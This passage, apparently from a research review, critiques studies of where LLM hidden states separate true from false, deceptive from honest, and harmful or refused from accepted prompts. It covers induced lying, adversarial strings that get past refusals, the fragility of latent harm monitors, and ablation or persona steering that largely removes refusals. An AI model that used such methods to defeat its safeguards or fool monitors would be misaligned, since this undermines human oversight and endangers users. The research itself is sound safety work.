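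The researchers applied their probes to the outputs of individual attention heads at the last token. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up the attention step, and each one in this model produces 128 numbers. In the early to middle layers, some probes trained under one instruction reached about 90% accuracy when tested under the other. After about layer 23, the accuracy of many probes fell far below chance, in some cases to 10%. A probe with 10% accuracy still separates most true statements from false ones, but it reverses the labels, so swapping them would give 90% accuracy. The weights of the honest and lying probes also changed from nearly parallel to nearly opposite.

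Layer 23 of 80 is at a relative depth of 0.29. In the rotation study described earlier, the honest and lying directions in Llama-3.1-8B began to diverge at around layer 9 of 32, a relative depth of 0.28. The agreement is only loose, because layer 9 marks the start of a gradual change, while layer 23 marks a reversal in many attention heads.

Campbell and colleagues also tested whether these layers affect the verdict. They ran the model under the lying instruction but replaced the attention outputs in layers 19 to 23 with those from an honest run, at the last 25 tokens. This raised the share of correct verdicts from 2% to 63%. They then used 50 science statements to select 46 heads in those layers. Replacing only these heads raised the share to 83% on the full set of science statements. The same heads worked less well on some other topics, such as inventions, where accuracy rose from 20% to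 40%, compared with 81% under the honest instruction.

These layers come well before the ones that directly push the output towards "True" or "False". Campbell and colleagues estimate that attention does little of this before layer 40 and most of it between layers 45 and 75. If the reversal at layer 23 reflects the coming answer, the model must represent that answer long before turning it into a word. The researchers leave open whether the reversed signal represents truth, the intention to lie or the answer.

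Long and colleagues compared the two instructions more directly, by measuring the distance between the centroid of all prompts with the deceptive instruction and that of all prompts with the honest one. They did this using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that translate a hidden state into a much longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero for any given prompt. Each feature is meant to correspond to a single recognisable property. The autoencoders for Llama have about 128,000 features at each layer, and those for Gemma have 16,384.

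In Llama, the cosine similarity between the honest and deceptive centroids fell sharply between layers 10 and 16 for both the city statements and CommonClaim. The Euclidean distance rose to a peak, and the two conditions shared a smaller fraction of their active features. In Gemma, the changes came later, mostly after layer 16. The honest and neutral centroids stayed close together at every layer of Llama, with a cosine similarity above 0.95 and more than 80% of their active features in common.

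The autoencoder results on CommonClaim, which Long and colleagues present as a success where PCA had failed, come from a different contrast than the PCA plots. The PCA plots compare true and false statements under a single instruction, while the autoencoder measurements compare one instruction with another. Every prompt in one condition contains "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", and every prompt in the other contains "honest", "truthful" and "correctly", so a PCA plot might have separated them too. Showing that the autoencoder recovers structure that PCA misses would require applying both methods to the same contrast.

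The different wording also makes it hard to attribute the shift to deception. The neutral condition helps a little, since adding a sentence about honesty hardly moved the centroid, but it doesn't control for words about dishonesty or for a request to give the wrong answer. A useful control would be to ask the model to write "True" for false statements and "False" for true ones, without mentioning lies. Campbell and colleagues included such a prompt, but the model mostly failed to follow it. Between 81% and 91% of its verdicts on science statements still matched the facts, depending on the opening words of the answer.

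The measure of shared features should also be interpreted with some caution. It counts a feature as active if its average value exceeds 0.000001. A feature with the value 1 for just one of the 4,450 CommonClaim statements averages about 0.0002, so it counts as much as a feature that is active for all of them. The Llama autoencoders were also trained on the base model, while the hidden states come from the chat version, so some features may not have their usual meaning.

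At each layer, Long and colleagues selected the two features whose average values changed most between the conditions. One feature at layer 16 was active almost only under the honest instruction, while one at layer 32 was active mainly under the deceptive one. They suggest that the middle layers suppress a signal for truth and the late layers strengthen the deceptive answer. This remains a hypothesis, because they did not change the features to see whether the verdicts changed. A feature that simply detects the word "dishonest" would show much the same pattern.

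### Deception without an instruction to deceive

Instructing a model to lie makes the prompts easy to label, but it also puts the label in the text. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead uses logic questions and labels the model's behaviour by whether its answers are consistent. Each question lists who can contact whom among 3 to 80 fictitious people and asks whether one person can reach another through a chain of contacts. In the relevant questions, one link is missing, so the correct answer is no. The researchers then ask a shorter question that depends on the same missing link. If the model gets the long question wrong and the short one right, they count this as deceptive, because they take the second answer to show what the model believed.

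The main results come from the answers of 16 models to 1,000 questions for each type and length, not from hidden states. The study visualises embeddings only as a further step, to look for possible causes. A plot that separated consistent from inconsistent answers would show that the model was in a different state when it contradicted itself, but not that it was deceiving anyone, because labelling an answer inconsistent doesn't establish deception.

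For example, a model that guesses at random on the long questions and gets 90% of the short ones right would have a deceptive behaviour score of 0.45. GPT-4o scored 0.449 on the direct form of the question with ten people. To address this problem, Wu and colleagues add a second score, which is far from zero only if the model consistently favours reporting either a complete chain of contacts or a broken one on questions of similar difficulty. They also ask each question in a reversed form, so that a preference for the word "yes" or "no" cancels out. These measures rule out pure guessing, but not honest mistakes that consistently go in one direction. A model that tends to fail to detect one missing link in a long list, but detects it in a short one, would score high on both measures. The groups in a plot might then reflect whether the model had detected the missing link.

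Question length would also confound a layer-by-layer comparison. Questions with more people are much longer and, at least in the stronger models, more often got inconsistent answers. A researcher should compare consistent and inconsistent answers to questions of the same length.

### Harmful and harmless requests

For harmful and harmless requests, the choice of layer seems to matter little. Sim and Park tested nine chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on seven safety benchmarks. They read the last token of the prompt at every layer. Averaged over the models, a probe had an AUROC of 0.933 at the final layer and 0.941 at the best layer. The two layers did equally well in Llama-3.1-8B, while the best layer was better by about 0.015 in the three Gemma models.

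The combined detector, Geometry-Lite, reached the average of 0.955 reported in the first section. At every layer, it computes three margins for a prompt, based on the centroids, the nearest neighbours and a trained linear boundary. A positive margin means the prompt looks safe, and a negative one means it looks unsafe. The improvement over a single layer is more noticeable when false alarms have to be rare. When 5% of safe prompts may be flagged, Geometry-Lite catches 75.0% of unsafe prompts, compared with 68.6% for the best single layer.

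To find out what the extra layers contribute, Sim and Park reduced each sequence of margins to 13 numbers and grouped them by what they describe. Some describe the level of the margin, such as its final value or the share of layers where it is negative. Others describe movement towards the unsafe side from one layer to the next, or the shape of the curve, such as the first layer where it crosses zero. They then trained detectors on each group separately:

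| Information used | Familiar benchmarks | Three hard benchmarks left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.954 | 0.821 |
| Movement between layers | 0.900 | 0.781 |
| Shape | 0.851 | 0.690 |
| All of them | 0.955 | 0.821 |

Movement between layers separates the prompts fairly well on its own, but it adds almost nothing once the detector has the level of the margin. Sim and Park conclude that the evidence of harm lies in margins that persist across layers, not in movement between layers.

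This result and the steady rise from about layer 8 that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* found in Llama-3.1-8B could come from the same curves, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a harmful prompt has margins of 0, −1, −2 and −3 at four successive layers, and a harmless one has 0, 1, 2 and 3. Both the final margins and the steps between layers separate the prompts. But if every prompt starts at zero, the steps add up to the final margin, so their sum gives no new information to a detector that already has the final margin. Sim and Park also count the average step over the whole model as information about level, so the two groups of measurements are less distinct than their names suggest.

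Their results therefore don't rule out a steady rise, but they don't show at which layers it happens, because a detector based on margins from all layers can work well whether the groups separate at layer 5 or at layer 15. The harm directions in the other study differ from layer to layer, so its rising curve shows better alignment with each layer's own direction, not that the model moves the prompt along one fixed direction.

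Sim and Park also tested how well the detectors transferred to new benchmarks, by training on six and testing on the seventh. The best single layer's average AUROC fell to 0.842, compared with 0.898 for Geometry-Lite. On the three hard benchmarks, the centroid margins alone (0.837) beat the neighbour margins and every combination of margins, the best of which was centroid plus linear (0.829). At a 5% false-alarm rate, the centroid detector caught 37.5% of unsafe prompts, compared with 29.1% for the full Geometry-Lite detector.

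The advantage of simple averages may depend mainly on one benchmark. Sim and Park report results by benchmark for a closely related detector, which projects prompts onto the difference-in-means direction at every layer, and for a detector that combines the trained linear boundaries. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a chatbot, the difference-in-means detector had the higher AUROC, at 0.877 against 0.799. The two were nearly equal on PKU-SafeRLHF, at 0.906 and 0.900, and the difference-in-means detector was worse on BeaverTails, at 0.733 against 0.767. A layer or measure chosen on one benchmark can therefore be the wrong choice for another.

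### Refused and accepted requests

Comparing refused with accepted requests is harder, because well-trained models rarely accept harmful ones. Xu tried to make Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct comply with 800 harmful requests by adding an optimised string of text to each. The model still refused 752 and clearly complied with 47. Xu also ran 800 benign requests without added text. For every response, harmful or benign, Xu averaged the hidden states of the first eight tokens.

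The signal-to-noise ratio between refused and accepted harmful requests peaked at layer 9 of 16, at 0.275. If the two groups are equally spread out, the distance between their centroids is about 0.74 times the distance from a typical response to its own centroid. The small number of accepted requests alone is unlikely to explain the peak, because with 33 accepted and 526 refused responses, chance would contribute roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

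Xu suggests that the peak shows where the model forms its intention to refuse or comply. The comparisons with benign requests make this less convincing. Refused and benign requests also differed most at layer 9 (ratio 0.568), as did accepted and benign requests (0.253). The model complied with both accepted and benign requests, so a decision about refusal can't explain the peak between them. The within-group spread may be smaller relative to other differences at that layer. Plotting the centroid distance and the spread separately would show which produces the peak.

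Because Xu took the hidden states from the response, they also reflect the words the model had already chosen. Refusals often begin with similar phrases, while the beginning of a useful answer depends on the question. This probably explains much of the larger ratio between refused and benign requests, as Xu also suggests. It could also contribute to the difference between refused and accepted requests.

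A small steering experiment supports a connection between this separation and the model's behaviour. At layer 9, Xu added a multiple of the vector from the accepted centroid to the refused one while the model responded again to 14 requests it had accepted. At a strength of 0.5, it refused 10 of them. At 1.5, it refused nine and gave two unclear responses, and it still answered all 50 benign requests normally. Xu steered only at layer 9, which had the highest ratio, so the experiment can't show whether steering works better there than at layer 5 or 12.

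### How far the studies agree

The following table puts the main results on a common scale, using relative depth.

| Contrast and model | What the researchers read and measured | Where the change occurs | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false city statements, Llama-3.1-8B (Long and colleagues) | Last prompt token, PCA plot | Layers 8 to 14 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| True and false statements on new topics or in new forms, Llama-3.1-8B (Long and colleagues) | Last prompt token, linear probe | Layers 9 to 16 | 0.28 to 0.50 |
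| The same in Gemma-2-9B (Long and colleagues) | Last prompt token, linear probe | Layers 16 to 21 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| Truth under honest and lying instructions, LLaMA-2-70b-chat (Campbell and colleagues) | Attention heads at the last token, transfer of probes | Around layer 23 | 0.29 |
| Honest and deceptive instructions, Llama-3.1-8B (Long and colleagues) | Last prompt token, centroids of autoencoder features | Layers 10 to 16 | 0.31 to 0.50 |
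| Harmful and benign requests, Llama-3.1-8B (*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*) | Last prompt token, cosine with a harm direction | Rises from about layer 8 | From 0.25 |
| Refused and accepted harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B (Xu) | First eight response tokens, signal-to-noise ratio | Peak at layer 9 | 0.56 |

The results appear to agree, but they are not independent. Four of the seven rows come from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the studies share a choice of token position that makes separation likely to start at a late layer. The last row also describes a peak, while the others describe a rise or a reversal.

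With a chat template, the last token of the prompt is usually the same marker for every prompt. Before the first layer, its hidden state in a Llama model is therefore identical for harmful and harmless requests, and the distance between the groups is zero. Any separation has to come from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, because the MLP can't create a difference from identical inputs. The rise after the first quarter of the layers thus shows when information about the contrast reaches the last token. The model may have represented the contrast in a much earlier layer at another token, such as the name of a weapon or the country in a false statement.

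The patching experiments by Campbell and colleagues show that much of the information that determined the verdict passed through tokens before the last one. When they replaced the outputs of the 46 heads at only the last token, the share of correct verdicts on science statements rose from 4.4% to 8.8%. It reached 35% when they replaced the outputs at the last five tokens, 70% with the last 15, and 83% with the last 25.

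If the token being compared is a different word in each group, the groups may separate early. In Aiersilan's comparison of true and false answers, the separation ratio was often highest before the first layer, apparently because of the words themselves. Averaging over all prompt tokens would also pick up differences in wording. To find out when a distinction first arises, researchers should therefore plot several token positions, including the words that carry the contrast as well as the last token.

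The choice of measure matters most in the later layers. For true and false statements, the probe curves flatten after the middle of the model. In the self-harm study, Cohen's d peaked in the middle of one model, while the probe's AUROC peaked near its end. For harmful requests, the final layer separated the groups almost as well as the best layer. It is therefore reasonable to say that separation at the last prompt token first becomes clear in the middle layers, but these results don't show that it is generally greatest there.

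The layer at which groups separate can depend on the data, even when everything else stays the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, a PCA plot separates true from false statements about cities from layer 8 onwards, but it doesn't separate true from false among more varied claims at any layer. When many layers perform about equally well, small differences between samples can change which one performs best, which may be why Tsatsos's best layer varied so widely within a single dataset.

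Differences between models are harder to judge, because few studies use the same prompts and measure on several models and report every layer. Long and colleagues did this for two models. The TTPD probes first exceeded 65% accuracy under all three instructions at layer 12 of 32 in Llama and at layer 19 of 42 in Gemma. The gap is seven layers, but it is smaller in relative depth, at 0.38 for Llama and 0.45 for Gemma. When a layer works well in one model, the layer at about the same relative depth is a sensible place to start searching in another, but the researcher still has to test the neighbouring layers.

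## Does the separation reflect the behaviour, or something that goes with it?

Two groups of prompts can separate not because of the labelled behaviour but because of a property that accompanies it, called a confound. If all the harmful prompts are short commands and all the harmless ones are long questions, their hidden states may separate by length and grammar. Held-out prompts and shuffled labels protect against separation by chance, but they can't expose a confound, because new prompts from the same two sources will separate just as well. To detect one, researchers can rewrite the prompts, compare groups in which the behaviour and the confound don't occur together, or alter the hidden states while the model runs.

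### Harmless requests in a harmful style

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, rewrote the prompts. They recorded the last token's hidden state at the last layer of seven chat models, and trained a classifier to separate a collection of malicious prompts from a collection of benign ones. The classifier was more than 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two collections.

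The classifiers' accuracy fell sharply on datasets they were not trained on. Wang and colleagues tested them on ordinary instructions from Dolly and harmful requests from HarmBench and AdvBench. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier trained on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTailsEval correctly classified 86% of the Dolly prompts, but only 29% of HarmBench and 42% of AdvBench. When the harmful questions came from ForbiddenQuestions instead, the figures were 94%, 7.5% and 15%. Sim and Park's detectors lost much less accuracy on benchmarks left out of training, but they were trained on six benchmarks rather than one pair of datasets.

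On the original task, a naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases did nearly as well as the hidden-state classifiers. It scored between 84% and 100%, and above 95% for most pairs of collections. So the collections differ greatly in vocabulary, though this doesn't show that the hidden-state classifiers relied on the same words.

The rewritten prompts are better evidence. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its structure, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Classifiers trained on the originals labelled 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites malicious, depending on the model and the collections. In PCA plots, the rewrites also appeared with the harmful originals.

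GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites, which changed their phrasing but not their harmless content. The accuracy of Llama's classifier rose from 21% on the rewritten AdvBench prompts to 96% on the paraphrases. Alarming words also misled the classifiers, which flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest, a benchmark that includes questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

The results by layer also show that high accuracy on familiar collections doesn't require anything we would call recognising harm. Classifiers trained on hidden states from the start of the model reached 94% to 98% accuracy on these collections, compared with over 99% in the middle and at the end. A hidden state from before any attention reflects only the last token itself, such as a question mark or a full stop. Even one layer later, the model can have done little to combine the words into a meaning.

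Safety training doesn't seem to be necessary either. On AdvBench, the classifier for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B got 47% of the prompts right, and the one for the chat version got 42% right.

### Style and harm in the same direction

Wang and colleagues conclude that such classifiers learn superficial patterns rather than the meaning of harmfulness. The rewrites show that the classifiers depend heavily on style, but the same results could occur even if the hidden states contained full information about harm.

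Suppose the first coordinate measures a prompt's style and the second measures its harmfulness. The harmful training prompts are at (8, 6) and the harmless ones are at (0, 0). The difference-in-means direction is then (0.8, 0.6), and the threshold halfway between the groups is at 5 along that direction.

| Prompts | Style | Harm | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, training style | 8 | 6 | 10 | Harmful |
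| Harmless, training style (the rewrites) | 8 | 0 | 6.4 | Harmful |
| Harmful, another style (an unseen collection) | 0 | 6 | 3.6 | Harmless |
| Harmless, another style (the paraphrases) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmless |

The labels follow style completely, as in the experiments. But within each style, every harmful prompt scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUROC is 1. The rewrites are also closer to the harmful originals (6 units) than to the harmless training prompts (8 units), which matches the PCA plots.

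The problem comes from the training data. Every harmful prompt had one style and every harmless prompt the other, so a classifier couldn't learn from the labels which coordinate to use. With pairs of harmful and harmless prompts that share a style, like Zheng and colleagues' questions with a common verb, it could learn only from the harm coordinate.

The paraphrases are also less informative than they look, because the classifiers labelled most unfamiliar prompts benign, including harmful ones from HarmBench, and might have labelled any paraphrase benign. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would have tested this. Comparing the originals' scores with those of their harmless rewrites would also have shown whether harm made any difference when the style was the same.

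### Whether the ranking survived

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them depends on where the threshold lies. In the example, a classifier that ranks the prompts in the new collection perfectly still misclassifies every harmful one. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUROC, so their results don't directly show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from the threshold.

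We can learn something from the harmless Dolly prompts, which the same classifiers scored with the same threshold. This table converts the published accuracies into the percentage of each collection that the classifiers flagged as malicious:

| Model | Trained on BeaverTailsEval: Dolly | Trained on BeaverTailsEval: HarmBench | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions: Dolly | Trained on ForbiddenQuestions: HarmBench |
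|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.4 | 29.5 | 9.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20.8 | 16.5 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0 | 29.0 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14.4 | 13.0 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.6 | 10.5 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.0 | 30.5 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4 | 21.0 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

In nine of the 14 cases, the classifiers flagged a smaller share of the harmful prompts than of the harmless ones. The ranking must have got worse, not just the threshold, because with the ranking intact they would still have flagged a larger share of the harmful prompts.

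How much worse it got is uncertain. For Gemma-3-27B trained on ForbiddenQuestions, a tenth of the Dolly prompts scored above every HarmBench prompt, so the AUROC can't be higher than 0.90. It could still be 0.90, because results at one threshold don't show how the remaining prompts rank. For Llama-3.1-8B trained on BeaverTailsEval, the figures are consistent with any AUROC from 0.25 to 0.90.

Training on more varied data preserves much of the classifiers' ranking of prompts. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gathered 18 collections with 105,000 prompts in total and tested classifiers on each collection after training them on the other 17. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC fell only from 0.996 to 0.912, but at the default threshold the classifier caught just 43% of the HarmBench prompts. Across four models, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

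A follow-up, *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), gives an AUROC of 0.81 for HarmBench alone, again for a Llama-3.1-8B classifier not trained on it. This is well above chance but far below the near-perfect scores on familiar collections.

Fomin's results also show why the confound is hard to remove. A classifier using Llama's last layer identified which collection a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Many of the collections are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so anything that identifies the collection also predicts the label. When Fomin removed the 16 directions that best identified the collections, performance on unseen collections fell by 1.75 percentage points, compared with 0.02 for random directions. The effect ranged from a gain of 21 points on one collection to a loss of 34 on another. The directions for source and for harm seem to overlap, so removing the source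 directions also removes some of the information about harm.

### Asking the model directly

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models whether each prompt was safe. Llama-3.1-8B was right about 99.8% of AdvBench, 99.5% of HarmBench and all of the Alpaca and Dolly prompts, and the other two were right at least 96.5% of the time. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness and that the classifiers don't use this knowledge.

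This test didn't include the harmless rewrites or XSTest, so a model that merely reacted to words like "bomb" could also have done well. The question is also part of the input, so the model may work out a verdict that it wouldn't work out when given the prompt alone.

David and Fomin found some support for the idea that the separation reflects something that goes with the behaviour. They added a short instruction after the prompt, asking the model to classify it, and read the hidden state at the end of the instruction. For Llama, this raised the AUROC on HarmBench from 0.81 to 0.91. The average over nine collections rose by 3.8 points when the instruction used the labels "malicious" and "benign", and by 3.6 points when it used the meaningless labels "A" and "B". An unrelated sentence didn't help. The improvement therefore seems to come from the request to classify. David and Fomin don't claim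 that their classifier detects harmfulness itself. The effect was similar in Gemma but small in Qwen, where the scores were already high.

Prompts with matched words give better evidence that hidden states contain more than vocabulary, even without a question. XSTest pairs harmless questions with unsafe ones that use the same alarming terms. Tsatsos found AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 for linear probes in four models, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. But the probes' scores had no common scale across benchmarks. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another benchmark for overcautious refusals.

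*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) applies the same idea to instructions that attackers hide in text read by AI agents. It compares each attack with a matching text without the attack. In new applications, the earliest layers were the worst at separating the two. High accuracy at the first layer, as in Wang and colleagues' experiments, is therefore a good reason to suspect a confound, and comparing matched prompts can confirm it.

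### Crossing harmfulness with refusal

Rewriting works well for style but not for refusal, because a model refuses most harmful requests precisely because they are harmful. To separate the two, researchers need the exceptions: harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. With these, there are four groups instead of two. Let μHR be the centroid of the harmful refused prompts, μHA that of the harmful accepted ones, and μBR and μBA the same for benign prompts. Then

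harm difference = ½[(μHR − μBR) + (μHA − μBA)]

refusal difference = ½[(μHR − μHA) + (μBR − μBA)]

Each formula compares prompts that differ in only one property. The two differences add up to μHR − μBA, the usual difference between refused harmful and accepted harmless prompts. A study with only those two groups measures the sum, so its data can't separate the contribution of harmfulness from that of refusal.

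For example, suppose the first coordinate records harm and the second records refusal. At one token position, the centroids are HR = (5, 1), HA = (5, 0), BR = (0, 1) and BA = (0, 0). At another, they are HR = (1, 5), HA = (1, 0), BR = (0, 5) and BA = (0, 0). The distance between HR and BA is 5.1 at both positions, so a two-group plot would look the same. But the difference comes mostly from harm at the first position and mostly from refusal at the second.

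Zhao and colleagues report something close to this. They computed one centroid for refused harmful instructions and another for accepted harmless ones at every layer of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. They then used cosine similarity to compare the exceptions, which were accepted harmful and refused harmless instructions, with both centroids. At the last token of the user's instruction, the exceptions were on average closer to the centroid that matched their harmfulness. At the last token of the chat template, they were closer to the centroid that matched whether the model had accepted or refused them. This reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, and in later layers in Llama 2.

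Cosine similarity is sensitive to a shared offset, as the second section showed, and the dividing line of zero is somewhat arbitrary. But the accepted harmful prompts scored higher than the refused harmless ones at the instruction token and lower at the template token, and moving the line can't reverse the order of the two groups.

The sources of the prompts are a bigger concern. The refused harmful prompts come from AdvBench and the similar JailbreakBench. The accepted harmful prompts at the template token come largely from Sorry-Bench, because the models refused almost everything in the other two. At the instruction token, Zhao and colleagues seem to have counted a prompt as accepted if the model complied when the final template markers were missing. If they did, the accepted harmful prompts may lie close to the refused ones at that position partly because they come from the same source,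 since AdvBench has many prompts that meet this criterion.

Similarly, all the refused harmless prompts come from XSTest, which also supplies some of the accepted harmless prompts. A stricter design would use the same prompts at both positions and draw accepted and refused prompts from the same collection.

### Prompts on which models disagree

In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) repeated the comparison with 15 models and controlled for the prompts themselves. Some prompts are more likely than others to make any model refuse, and a score could reflect this general tendency rather than one model's decision, so the researchers looked at prompts that one model refused and another accepted.

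For two models A and B, they took all the prompts that only one of the two had refused and calculated an AUROC for how well A's score ranked the prompts A had refused above those B had refused. They did the same for B's score and B's refusals, added the two AUROCs and subtracted 1. If both scores depended only on the prompt, an AUROC of 0.7 for A would mean 0.3 for B, and the result would be 0. If each score follows its own model's decision, the result is positive.

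They tested Latent Guard, the harm detector that Zhao and colleagues built by averaging their cosine measure over all layers. It gave 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the template token. For comparison, the model's probability of starting its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. This confirms that the two positions differ in the way Zhao and colleagues described, on a set of prompts where the model sometimes refused and sometimes accepted both harmful and harmless requests.

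When Mishra and colleagues examined the template token layer by layer, the score was almost unrelated to the particular model's decision in the first 30% of layers. The link strengthened from about the middle layers and was strongest in the last ones. The early reversal in Llama 3 and Qwen2 may therefore reflect something other than the decision, such as alarming wording. XSTest questions contain alarming words, while the harmful requests that a model answers often don't, so grouping prompts by alarming wording would sort both kinds of exception the same way as grouping them by refusal.

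The instruction token's harm signal was also fragile. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with violent-sounding words. Latent Guard's median AUROC was 0.62. A classifier based on word counts did better in every model, with a median of 0.75. Part of this gap comes from the classifier's larger training set, but Latent Guard reached only 0.65 with the same 2,000 examples per class. Its scores for harmful and harmless prompts overlapped heavily, so a better threshold would not have solved the problem.

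Linear probes at the same token reached 0.81, about the same as classifiers using general-purpose sentence embeddings of the text (0.79 to 0.81). Much of what these probes detect could therefore come from the text, without any judgement specific to the model. The clearest exception was prompts with a persuasive justification. On these, a probe trained on 2,000 examples per class beat a comparable embedding classifier by 0.11 in AUROC, and did better in all 15 models.

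Refusal labels can also be inaccurate. Both studies counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase from a list, such as "Sorry, I cannot". Mishra and colleagues had the responses to 135 supposedly accepted harmful requests checked, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitised answers, or refusals in different words. An "accepted harmful" group can therefore contain many requests that the model did not really accept.

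### Steering and ablation

Even a well-crossed comparison shows only what the hidden states contain, not what the model does with it. To study that, researchers change the hidden states and observe the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the difference-in-means direction, as described in the first section. Ablation removes a hidden state's position along that direction:

h′ = h − (v · h)v

where v is the direction as a vector of length 1. For the two squares from the earlier sections, v is (1, 0), so ablation sets every first coordinate to zero and makes the two groups identical.

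A shared offset can make ablation move the hidden states much further than intended. If every first coordinate is 100 larger, ablation moves the hidden states by about 103.5 units to remove a difference of 5. Setting the coordinate to its average of 103.5 instead removes the same difference but moves no hidden state by more than 3.5.

Andy Arditi and colleagues applied these methods to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and most later work builds on theirs. They computed a direction by taking the difference between the centroids of harmful and harmless instructions at the template tokens after the instruction. Adding this direction made chat models refuse harmless requests, and removing it made them comply with harmful ones without much damage to their other abilities.

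The "refusal direction" is named for these effects, not for the groups used to define it. Harmful and harmless prompts differ both in how harmful they are and in whether the model refuses them, so the direction could combine the two differences. The experiments alone don't show which one changes the behaviour, because making a model represent a request as harmful should also make it refuse.

### Two directions with opposite effects

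To test for this problem, Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful and harmless prompts at the instruction token, and a refusal direction from refused and accepted prompts at the template token. Adding the refusal direction at its best layer made Llama 3 refuse every harmless instruction, while adding the harmfulness direction made it refuse 94%, as mentioned in the first section. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction was much less effective. The two directions were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

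To tell them apart, the researchers followed each request with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. If the model represents a request as more harmful, its answer should switch from "No" to "Certainly", whereas a stronger tendency to refuse should favour "No".

That is roughly what happened. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made Qwen2 switch to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests led to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question. The researchers adapted the wording to each model because the models sometimes ignored the question and answered the original request.

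The harmfulness direction led to refusals in the ordinary setting and to "Certainly" in this one, so it can't simply promote words of refusal or agreement. This result is much stronger evidence than a rise in refusals alone, but a direction for dangerous-sounding topics could still have the same effects.

The comparison isn't quite equal, because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but the refusal direction to all tokens. They did this because the refusal direction had almost no effect when added to the request alone, whereas the harmfulness direction changed the verdict when added to those same tokens. A useful further test would be to add the harmfulness direction to all tokens too.

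Qwen2's representation of harmfulness also varied with the kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for each category of harm. For the category covering hate, harassment and violence, the harmfulness direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those of the other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. Subtracting this category's harmfulness direction from its requests made the model answer "No" every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning did so for 32% of them, and subtracting the average direction over all categories for 52%. A centroid difference therefore depends on the kinds of harm in the dataset, and a change in the mix of topics could look like a change in how strongly the model represents harm.

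### What an intervention can and can't show

A successful steering experiment shows that a direction can change the behaviour, but not that the model normally relies on it. A failed ablation doesn't show that the model ignores the direction, either. To illustrate both points, suppose a late layer causes a refusal whenever the sum of three coordinates, a + b + c, exceeds 5. Both a and b are 6 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones, while c is 0 for every prompt.

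Adding 6 to c makes the model refuse harmless requests, although c plays no part in its ordinary refusals. The model does use a, but setting a to 0 changes nothing because b alone still exceeds 5. The ordinary refusals stop only when both a and b are set to 0.

Fomin saw a similar backup in classifiers. After he removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular collections, the AUROC fell by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features compensated. An intervention can also fail because it uses the wrong token, layer or strength. If Zhao and colleagues had added the refusal direction only to the request, they might have concluded that it did not influence the answer.

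Successful ablation is better evidence than successful steering that the model normally uses a direction, because ablation removes something the model had computed. It still needs a comparison with ablating a random direction and a check that the model can perform other tasks. Another option is to replace a harmless prompt's value along the direction with the value from its matched harmful prompt. This keeps the change within the range that occurs naturally, while adding a large vector may go beyond it.

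### Persona and refusal

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, used steering and ablation to study how a model's adopted character affects refusal. They computed a "compliant persona" direction for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B from two sets of instructions, one telling the model to answer every question fully and the other telling it to be evasive, suspicious or unhelpful.

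Steering with this direction at layer 20 reduced Llama's refusal rate on 313 harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%, and Qwen's from 69.0% to 31.9%. But only 42% of Llama's steered responses counted as harmful. Another 56% were neither refusals nor harmful, and Zhong and Li describe such responses as typically incoherent or off-topic.

They then combined this steering with other changes in Llama:

| Change in addition to persona steering at layer 20 | Refusals |
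|---|---|
| None | 1.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% |
| Add the refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Add the refusal direction at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Remove the persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% |

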